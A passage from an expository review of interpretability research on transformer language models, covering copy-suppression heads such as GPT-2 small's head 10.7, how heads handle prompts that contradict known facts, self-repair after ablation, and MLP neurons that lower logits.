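### Negative name movers and anti-induction heads

If the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 are doing copy suppression in IOI, they should attend to "Mary" only because the name movers have copied it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with the name movers' output on a prompt with three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names in the original prompt. The difference in attention between "Mary" and the first "John" averaged 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head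 11.10.

They also traced 10.7's preference for attending to "Mary" to its sources. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and the query is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so the score splits into one term for each component. The largest terms came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on the query side and from the first MLP on the key side. These supply the two inputs that copy suppression requires, a prediction of "Mary" at the end of the prompt and the identity of the earlier "Mary" token.

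Copy suppression also explains why head 10.7 stops opposing the correct answer when the name movers are missing, since there is then no prediction of "Mary" to suppress. Together, 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the later heads' compensation for the missing name movers. But copy suppression doesn't fully explain why the direct effect of 10.7 turned positive in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If the head attended equally to both names and suppressed them equally, its effect on the logit difference should be close to zero.

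Copy suppression also describes anti-induction heads. Take a text in which "Barack Obama" appears, followed later by another "Barack". An induction head attends to "Obama" and raises its logit. A copy-suppression head in a later layer responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "Obama" and lowering its logit. Only the induction head searches for what followed the first "Barack", although the later head appears to do so too. This is why head 10.7 can act as an anti-induction head on repeated text and still attend to "Mary" in IOI, where searching for what followed an earlier copy of the current token would lead it to "the".

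The main evidence that this holds for other heads is the correlation between their anti-induction scores and their suppression of names in IOI. But a correlation between outputs can't show that the heads share a mechanism. Removing the induction heads and checking whether the anti-induction heads still attend to "Obama" would be a stronger test, equivalent to the name mover test in IOI.

McDougall and colleagues conclude from this that a head can have a large effect on a task without containing anything specific to it, and that researchers who study one narrow set of prompts can easily mistake a general behavior for a specialized one. Campregher and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, reached a similar conclusion about heads that help models state facts when the prompt contradicts them. Strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts, which suggests that they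 suppress copying in general, not just false statements.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) later found the same behavior in head 10.7 using a different method. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately with few features, and nobody specifies in advance what the features should represent.

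In layer 10, they found features that are activated by earlier occurrences of a token in the context and strongly lower that token's logit. To find which heads write a feature, they split its direction into 12 parts, one for each head in the layer, and compared the lengths of the parts. Head 10.7 contributed most to the suppression features. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, the two authors the papers share, knew what 10.7 was supposed to do, but the autoencoder's training did not use that knowledge.

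The same study suggests that few heads have one main role. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were clearly related in only 14 heads, and they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

### The unexplained part of the query

The second step is the weakest part of the account. In the simplest version, 10.7 attends to "love" because the residual stream contains the unembedding direction of "love". The QK table shows that this direction would be enough to produce the right match, but not that the head depends on it in practice. *All's Fair in Love and Love* describes how the team long believed that the head did depend on it, because none of their experiments up to then could have shown otherwise.

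They then tested the idea by intervening on the query. For each earlier token, they recomputed the attention score using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction. They left the head's keys and OV circuit unchanged. This recovered only 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence.

The worst failures often involved proper nouns. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalized word nine times as often as the restricted version did. McDougall and colleagues then let the query use the directions of related tokens, such as plurals and capitalized forms, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The recovered effect rose to 61% on text they had not used for fitting.

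Of 6,000 predictions, 57 still differed substantially from the normal model's. In 39 of those, the head attended most to a capitalized word, a much higher share than such words make up in normal text. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that their method missed cases of copy suppression, not that the head was doing something else. That is plausible, but the fitted scales and offsets complicate the result because they describe how readily head 10.7 attends to each token without explaining why it attends to some more than others.

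The effective embedding doesn't fully account for the keys either. Among the predictions where head 10.7 helped most, the tokens it attended to most received an average attention of 0.21. When McDougall and colleagues reduced those tokens' keys to their effective embeddings, the median change in attention was −0.09. They came closer to the original attention by running the model with attention limited to the current token and the start of the text, and taking the keys from the residual stream just before 10.7. The median change was then −0.06, so later layers evidently add something to a token's representation that the effective embedding lacks, even without information from the surrounding words.

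In IOI, McDougall and colleagues split each name mover's contribution to the query into a part along the unembedding direction of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the negative head's preference for "Mary", but they could not say what it represents. When they added increasing amounts of the "Mary" direction alone to the query, the negative heads attended more and more to "Mary".

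The two parts of the query tend to matter on the same prompts. In OpenWebText, when restricting the query to the predicted token's direction changed the attention a lot, restricting it to the perpendicular part usually did too. McDougall and colleagues argue that if 10.7 had a second, unrelated reason to attend to tokens, some prompts should depend on only one part, but they found few such prompts. The perpendicular part may therefore be another sign of the same prediction, written by the same components. Sparse autoencoders have not settled this, because Kissane and colleagues used them to study what heads write and left most of the work on what determines where heads attend to later research.

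Without a full account of the query, researchers can use the three steps to predict which logit 10.7 will lower on a given prompt, but not by how much. The amount matters because the head suppresses correct repetitions as well as wrong ones. In "All's fair in love and", it lowers the wrong repetition, "love", enough to change the top prediction. In IOI, it lowers the correct one, "Mary", but usually not enough to put it below "John".

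## Suppression in other models, and when context contradicts facts

McDougall and colleagues explained copy suppression in one head of one small model. They found signs of it in larger models but acknowledge that they don't understand the mechanism there. Later studies found heads in several models that lower the logits of repeated words. These studies often examined what determines whether a model outputs a fact it has learned or a false statement from the prompt.

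### GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK test for attention to predicted tokens on all 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium (24 layers of 16). The two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative heads in IOI. The QK test uses only the weights and doesn't involve names, so this overlap is good evidence that both heads attend to predicted tokens as 10.7 does. The third head stood out less clearly and may be negative for some other reason. McDougall and colleagues did not run CSPA on GPT-2 Medium, so there is no equivalent of the 76.9% figure for these heads.

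They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia models do not have tied embeddings and were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Copy suppression therefore requires neither. But the only evidence from Pythia is a comparison of anti-induction and IOI scores, which doesn't show why the heads attend where they do.

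### A negative head that helps

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium and found a negative mover head, 19.1, that improves the model's answers. In the paper's example, Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives a ring to someone, so the answer is "Matthew". Head 19.1 attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the logit of "Robert". By contrast, heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small mostly attend to the correct name and lower its logit.

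When Merullo and colleagues patched the path from each head in GPT-2 Medium to the logits, head 19.1 had the largest effect on the logit difference. The model preferred the correct name on all 1,000 of their prompts. They suggest the larger model may be capable of something more sophisticated, since it can lower the wrong name's logit without opposing the name movers. However, 19.1 raises the IOI score, so it should not be among the three most negative heads that McDougall and colleagues identified. GPT-2 Medium probably has both heads like 19.1 and negative heads.

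It is unclear whether 19.1 performs copy suppression. A copy-suppression head should attend to the name that the model is about to predict, here "Matthew". Merullo and colleagues looked for the heads that influence 19.1's query and found mainly 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, none of which is among the main name movers. They found no pattern in what 16.0 and 18.2 attend to. So 19.1 lowers the logit of the token it attends to, as 10.7 does, but a different mechanism seems to determine which token that is.

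A second task showed that head 19.1 can suppress more than names. In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects with their colors and asks for the color of one. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colors but is right only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 has little effect here because it attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is inactive.

When Merullo and colleagues then forced 19.1 to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 78.1%. Doing the same to three heads that act like the S-inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and doing both raised it to 93.7% without causing any new mistakes. The experiment shows that 19.1 lowers the logits of colors as well as names when it attends to them. It does not show that the model could find the wrong colors by itself, because the researchers had to specify them.

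*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports similar heads in trained Pythia models of three sizes. The researchers replaced each head's output with an average and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. All three selected heads attend strongly to the second occurrence of the repeated name:

| Model | Head | Name it mainly attends to | Effect on the IOI score |
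|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10.7 and 11.10 | Correct name | Lowers it |
| GPT-2 Medium | 19.1 | Repeated name | Raises it |
| Pythia-160M | 8.9 | Repeated name (attention 0.93) | Raises it |
| Pythia-410M | 12.12 | Repeated name (0.34) | Raises it |
| Pythia-1B | 11.0 | Repeated name (0.53) | Raises it |

The table does not show that suppression becomes more helpful in other models. The Pythia researchers selected heads that help with the task, so they could not have picked a head like 10.7, and their smallest model is about the size of GPT-2 small.

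Heads can also suppress copying without responding to it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which one head copies tokens and another attends to the same tokens but lowers their logits. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot read what the copying head has written. It seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's output, but unlike head 10.7, it can't detect a prediction and correct it. A head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to is therefore not necessarily using the three-step mechanism.

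### When the prompt says that London is the capital of Poland

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital is. The model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from training. A head that suppresses copying would favor "Warsaw", and so would a head that stores geographical facts.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 prompts that pair countries with the wrong capitals. They let the model write a full sentence and checked which city it contained. Models recalled the true capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and copied the false capital less often when that city was common. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on what they had learned in training.

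To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues measured each head's contribution to the difference between the two cities' logits. In Pythia-1.4B, head 15.7 favored the true capital most consistently, and they called it a memory head. They then multiplied the head's value vectors, from which it computes its output, by a constant. Multiplying by −0.7, which reverses the output and slightly weakens it, raised the share of false capitals from 26% to 86% and cut the share of true ones from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised the share of true capitals only to 50%.

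Yu and colleagues interpret head 15.7 as promoting geographical information, but their score cannot distinguish raising "Warsaw" from lowering "London". They also split the head's OV matrix into its main output directions and found that many corresponded to place names. This shows which words the head affects, but the sign of each direction is arbitrary, so a head that suppresses place names could produce the same list.

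One result in Yu and colleagues' appendix fits suppression well. Before they reversed the head, 7,961 of the model's answers began by repeating the prompt's wording, "The capital of [country] is". Afterward, 57,440 did, and 92% of those gave the false capital. Reversing a head that opposes copying would make it copy, which would explain both the repeated wording and the false answers. Yu and colleagues also guessed that turning the head down encourages copying, but they did not test this.

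Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, measured the logits of the true and false answers separately. They built prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with true and false endings. They ran 10,000 prompts each on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small preferred the false answer 96% of the time.

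Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small favored the true answer most. They supplied 33% and 37% of all the contributions that lowered the false answer's logit relative to the true one's. Both heads attended mainly to the false answer, "Google", and each lowered its logit by more than a point. Neither raised the logit of the true answer, "Apple", by much. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

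Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that these two heads gave to the false word by 5, leaving their other attention weights unchanged. The share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads (17.28, 20.18 and 21.8) raised the share from 30% to about 50%. They tried several multipliers and kept the one that produced the most true answers, so these figures are the best case.

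### False statements or any copied word

The heads may suppress "Google" because they detect that it is false, or they may suppress any word the model is about to copy, true or false. Ortu and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations because the statement in every prompt was false. They describe the heads as suppressing counterfactual information, but also note that their findings agree with copy suppression.

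Campregher and colleagues reproduced most of Ortu and colleagues' results, then tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods or copying in general. They changed the prompts so that the first sentence was true, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make the model less likely to answer "Apple" if they suppress copying in general, but should hardly affect these prompts if they suppress only falsehoods.

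The share of true answers fell steadily as the heads' attention to the stated answer increased. GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time with attention multiplied by 5, and less than 70% with attention multiplied by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a multiplier of 10, and its other outputs were mostly "the" or "also", which don't answer the question. In those cases the model no longer repeated "Apple", but it didn't give a better answer either.

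This is good evidence that the heads don't act only on false statements. If a head didn't attend to true statements, it would have almost no attention to multiply, so strengthening it would have little effect. The IOI results also support this, since 10.7 suppresses "Mary" even though "Mary" is correct. But a multiplier of 10 is far outside the heads' normal range, so the test doesn't rule out that they normally attend somewhat less to true statements than to false ones. Comparing their unmodified attention on matched true and false prompts would test this.

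### Where the true answers come from

If the heads only suppress copying, strengthening them can't supply a missing fact, so the true answer has to be available from somewhere else. Campregher and colleagues noticed that for 62% of GPT-2 small's prompts, that answer is part of the subject's name. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "Microsoft Office 2007" and "Honda Aviator". On prompts like these, the model can answer correctly by copying a word from the subject's name instead.

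With the multiplier set to 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts that contained it. On the other prompts, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time and neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. The intervention increased attention only to the false word, so it did not suppress the true answer where it appeared in the subject's name. Much of the apparent improvement in factual recall therefore came from the model copying the true answer from the prompt instead of the false one.

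Pythia-6.9B depended less on these hints. On prompts without hints, strengthening its three heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. A larger model has probably stored more of the facts, so the true word is more often the top prediction once the false one is suppressed.

Dotsinski and colleagues found the same limit by rewording the prompts. They kept the false statement but replaced the repeated sentence with a question, so that the model could not just continue the repetition. Without any intervention, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on about half of the 4,329 reworded prompts. Multiplying the two heads' attention by 5 cut the number of false answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and more than 1,300 answers were neither. Their reported success rate of 94% leaves out the answers that were neither. The model gave the true answer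 on 64% of all the prompts.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found a flaw in the data from Ortu and colleagues, who had meant to include only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. After the correction, strengthening the heads in GPT-2 small still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, so the flaw does not explain the main effect.

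The effect depends on the subject matter. More than half of the original prompts for GPT-2 small were about vehicles or computers, where product names often contain the manufacturer's name. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, strengthening heads 10.7 and 11.10 made true answers more common than false ones only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecom.

Some heads also specialize by topic. Campregher and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 favored the true answer in every category they compared, but by different amounts. The differences between categories were much larger in Pythia-6.9B. Head 20.18 had a strong effect when the answer was a place or a language but little effect when it was an organization. Head 24.5 favored the false answer for places and the true one for languages. Its average effect across the dataset was close to zero, so a researcher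 looking only at the average would probably have ignored it.

This specialization is compatible with general copy suppression if "general" means that a head suppresses true and false words alike, though not necessarily every kind of word. The specialization could also explain why Yu and colleagues' memory head stopped working as intended outside geography. When they applied the same scaling to CounterFact prompts, the model gave both true and false answers less often, and more of its answers were neither.

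### Few tests in larger models

Researchers have rarely tested copy suppression in larger open models. Dotsinski and colleagues applied Ortu and colleagues' method to Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than Pythia-6.9B but similar in size. One head, 27.20, strongly favored the false answer, but support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off 27.20 raised the share of true answers only from 15% to about 22%, as did multiplying by 5 the attention of the two heads that most favored the true answer.

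Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama lacks a small set of strong suppressing heads or the logit lens failed to find them. The lens is unreliable on some models, and about half of the final logits for both answers appeared only in Llama's last layer. They could not explain why. They also did not check whether the two heads they strengthened were suppressing the false word because the model was about to copy it.

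Finding heads that matter for a behavior would not answer the question either. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In one case, ablating a head in Qwen2.5-7B damaged the model's answers about adding times, and restoring the head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired most of the damage. But when Quirke copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the model did not switch to addition. Copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised the addition answer's score more than copying it from the addition prompt did. The head mattered for the task, but its output did not specify which operation to perform.

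For copy suppression, the equivalent test would be to change which word a large model is about to copy and see whether the head's attention shifts to match. McDougall and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small by altering what the name movers wrote. None of the studies of Pythia-6.9B or Llama 3.1 8B described here ran this test, so the evidence from these models is mainly about what the heads suppress and much less about what causes them to suppress it.

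## Self-repair after a component is removed

Ablating a head that matters for a task often changes the output much less than the head's direct effect would suggest, because later components change their outputs in response. Researchers call this self-repair, and suppression causes some of it. If a head lowers a word's logit because earlier heads have copied that word, ablating the earlier heads also removes the suppression, so the logit falls less than expected.

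### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers in GPT-2 small. They knocked out all three known name movers, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching with those heads still knocked out, and picked the eight heads that now raised the logit difference most as the backup name movers.

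In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. One mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses, which in IOI means the second "John". "Backup" therefore describes what the heads do after the knockout, but they are also active before it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remeasured the same heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* while developing a method for finding backups. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

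A rise in the backup heads' direct contribution does not prove that this change preserved the answer. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers while holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads account for part of the repair. Holding eight random heads fixed instead lowered it by a further 0.27 on average, but the runs varied so much that the true figure could be zero. The 0.57 drop is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backup heads' contribution, presumably because other components compensate more when the backup heads cannot.

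Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from the dropout used in GPT-2's training. A network trained with dropout will make fewer errors if it can do a task in more than one way.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model that had been trained without dropout. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The model, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball".

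For each attention and MLP layer, researchers compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. Ablation should lower the logit by at least as much as the direct effect, since it also removes information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the top prediction's logit much more than before. The direct effects of the other attention layers hardly changed, but many of the late MLP layers, which had lowered that logit in the intact model, now lowered it less.

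A toy model in the paper shows how two quite different arrangements can hide the effect of an ablation. A component outputs x, which equals u in the intact model, and a later component adds f:

```
y = x + f

erasure:      f = −x
replacement:  f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u
```

Setting the earlier component's output x to 0 leaves the sum y unchanged with both erasure and replacement. With erasure, y stays at 0 because the later component always cancels the earlier one. With replacement, y stays at u because the later component supplies what is missing. The later component's contribution f rises by exactly u in both cases, so that rise can't distinguish erasure from replacement. The two differ in the intact model, where f is −u with erasure and 0 with replacement.

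Chinchilla seems to repair itself both through later attention layers and through MLP layers that reduce their opposition to the top prediction. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, the later attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did much of the compensating after ablations in earlier layers, but after ablations at layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that opposed the top prediction less strongly. At that layer, a linear fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

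Most of the self-repair at that depth is therefore a reduction in suppression. The experiments treat each layer as a unit, so they don't show which neurons are responsible or what those neurons respond to.

The results also show that self-repair doesn't require dropout. Dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2, which McGrath and colleagues did not test. They conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would favor networks that can cope with the damage. Repair through reduced suppression doesn't need such an explanation, because a component that suppresses predictions for some other reason will automatically do less when there is less to suppress.

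### How copy suppression produces repair

In IOI, the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" because the name movers copy "Mary". Removing the name movers therefore removes most of this suppression, so the logit difference partly recovers even if no other head increases the logit of "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues calculated how much of the repair comes from these two heads. They measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before ablating the name movers (x) and afterward (y). A head's share of the self-repair is its own change divided by the total change:

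```
share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / sum over later heads i of (y_i − x_i)
```

The formula treats reduced opposition and increased support the same way, so a head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 counts as much as one that goes from 0 to 1. By this measure, heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the self-repair.

The figure is a share of the compensation by later attention heads, so it leaves out anything the MLPs do. That compensation is a net total, so a head whose contribution falls after the ablation makes the denominator smaller. The figure comes from one task in one small model, so it is weak evidence of how much self-repair is due to copy suppression in general.

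Backup heads also contribute to the repair, but they respond to the name movers in the opposite way:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When the name movers copy "Mary" | Attend to "Mary" more | Attend to "Mary" less |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| When the name movers are missing | Lower its logit less | Raise its logit more |

McDougall and colleagues found evidence in the weights for the first row. For the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, they combined the matrix that determines what a name mover writes with the matrix that determines where a later head attends. A copied name tended to attract the attention of the negative heads and repel that of the backup heads.

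It is less clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues removed the unembedding direction of "Mary", which influences the negative heads, from the signal reaching the backup heads' queries, and most backup heads behaved much as before. The name movers must therefore also write something else that reduces the backup heads' attention to "Mary".

Rushing and Nanda (2024) suggest in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the name movers and backup heads respond to the same signal. In their account, an early component marks that a name needs copying, the first suitable head copies it, and that head's output also cancels the mark. If the first head is missing, the mark remains and a later head responds to it. They use the term "iterative inference hypothesis" for the more general idea that each layer improves on a running guess at the answer.

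To support their hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began copying names. But this amounts to deleting everything between the two groups of heads, so it does not show which deleted component had been suppressing the backup heads. Rushing and Nanda also point to evidence against their hypothesis, such as their impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired. Gong and colleagues later found signs of repair after removing induction, duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads, but their method's ranking of the heads agreed only weakly with the repair that each head carried out (average rank agreement of 0.12).

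### Self-repair on ordinary text

IOI and the factual prompts are narrow tests, and McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on samples of ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as

```
self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE
```

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

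The analysis concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, because a head has little direct effect on most tokens. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the repair was incomplete and varied a lot between heads in the same layer.

Self-repair varied even more between tokens. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for single heads in Pythia-410M, some tokens showed hardly any repair. On others, the repair was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For head 20.14, they found no clear relationship between its direct effect on a token and the damage from ablating it. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, and identified two mechanisms that contribute.

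### Repair through LayerNorm

The first mechanism is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output. Ablating heads in the last layer still changes the logits less than the heads' direct effect would predict. This must come from the rescaling, because no later attention head or MLP can compensate.

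With S as the rescaling factor in the intact model (σ in the formula for logits) and S′ as its value after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive

```
Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE
```

The factor is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector. A head that strongly supports the correct token usually writes in the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the vector and makes S′ smaller than S. Since the model divides the stream by this factor, the remaining contributions are scaled up.

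A small change in length can matter because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution leaves 9.5, and multiplying by 1.02 gives 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The self-repair is 0.19, although no head or neuron has reacted to the ablation.

The effect depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, resample-ablating that head reduced the rescaling factor on 91%, mean-ablating it on 99% and zero-ablating it on all. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

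Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They treat this figure as rough. To get a stable average, they used only the top 2% of tokens and clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, but their calculation divides by the head's direct effect. If total repair restored 60% of that effect, LayerNorm would account for half of the repair.

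Later experiments suggest that LayerNorm matters less for some kinds of repair. Gong and colleagues kept LayerNorm's rescaling factors at their normal values while removing the name movers, and the IOI backup heads retained about 80% of their increase in importance. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in three neurons that oppose the model's answer. However, they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, and a replacement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They say their result does not carry over to deletion, so it doesn't contradict the 30% estimate.

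### Erasure and anti-erasure

The second mechanism is a reduction in suppression. Erasure, in Rushing and Nanda's terms, means that a later component partly cancels an earlier one's effect on a logit. They call the loss of this cancellation anti-erasure. In their example, an early component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N responds by subtracting 0.7x:

```
intact model:  P + N = x − 0.7x = 0.3x
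P ablated:     P + N = 0 + 0    = 0
```

When P is ablated, its direct effect falls by x but the logit falls by only 0.3x, so the self-repair is 0.7x. No other component has replaced P. Before the ablation, P added x and N subtracted 0.7x, and the net 0.3x they gave the token is now gone. The self-repair would also be 0.7x if a backup head had added that much after the ablation, but the token would then have kept most of its support. The self-repair score therefore doesn't show whether any of the original behavior was preserved.

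Erasure requires N to respond to P's output. If an earlier component drives both N and P instead, ablating P leaves N's contribution of −0.7x unchanged, and the logit falls by the full x.

Copy suppression is erasure by attention heads, and Rushing and Nanda looked for erasure in individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer, and studied the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. The neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole had usually been raising that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the erasure inside it.

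A few neurons can do much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons do this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in a final layer also changed by small amounts that mostly cancelled out, so a few strong neurons account for only part of the change in that layer.

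### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that after an ablation, later components are doing what they always do, only with a different input. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that the model detects damage and responds to it. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it compares only two states. A component that switches on after a failure could produce the same change as one that always responds in proportion to its input.

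They therefore varied the signal in steps. With λ as its strength, 1 is the signal in the intact model, 0 is a neutral midpoint and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. If a later component responds in proportion, its contribution to the correct answer should follow a straight line:

```
contribution(λ) = own + γ × λ
```

When γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal gets weaker. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump.

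Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they varied the strength of the one or two neurons that carried about half of its preference for the right verdict. They then measured the contributions of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, that raise or lower the logits of words related to truth. For 68 of them, the slope of contribution against strength was reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. The researchers acknowledge that this shows the response is smooth, but that other smooth curves might fit as well as a straight line.

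The IOI experiment varied the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the responses of ten heads in the next two layers. Seven heads responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, more than twice that of the other nine combined. Head 11.10 did not fit a line at first because it responds to the name movers largely through 10.7.

This is good evidence that head 10.7 opposes the name movers all the time, rather than compensating only when they fail. It is less informative about the other heads. Ahmad and colleagues call every component with a negative slope a "counterweight", but a backup head that always raises the logit of "Mary", and raises it more when the name movers are weak, also has a negative slope. The backup heads respond gradually, which agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that their contribution grew as more name movers were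 removed, but this does not make them suppressing heads.

Ahmad and colleagues claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Their results support this for components that respond to a changed signal, but repair through LayerNorm results from the length of the residual stream and does not depend on components responding in this way.

Opposition between layers may be common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, typically with a cosine similarity between −0.15 and −0.3, while layers further apart did not. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed how strongly the next layer opposed it, so the effect was causal.

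Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the next layer's opposition, much as in the example of P and N. But Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the residual stream rather than logits, so a layer may be reversing information that has no direct effect on the next token. They also didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the negative heads there.

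## Neurons and layers that push predictions down

Copy suppression needs an attention head because it depends on finding an earlier word in the prompt. An MLP processes each position separately, so it can't do this, but its neurons can still lower logits. According to the leading account of MLPs in 2022, this effect had little importance.

### The promotion view

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treated an MLP layer as a sum of small updates, one for each neuron. An active neuron adds its fixed vector of output weights to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Leaving out normalization, its effect on the logit of token t is

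```
effect(t) = activation × ( w_out · u(t) )
```

An effect of 1 multiplies the token's probability by about 2.7, and an effect of −1 divides it by about 2.7, before the softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

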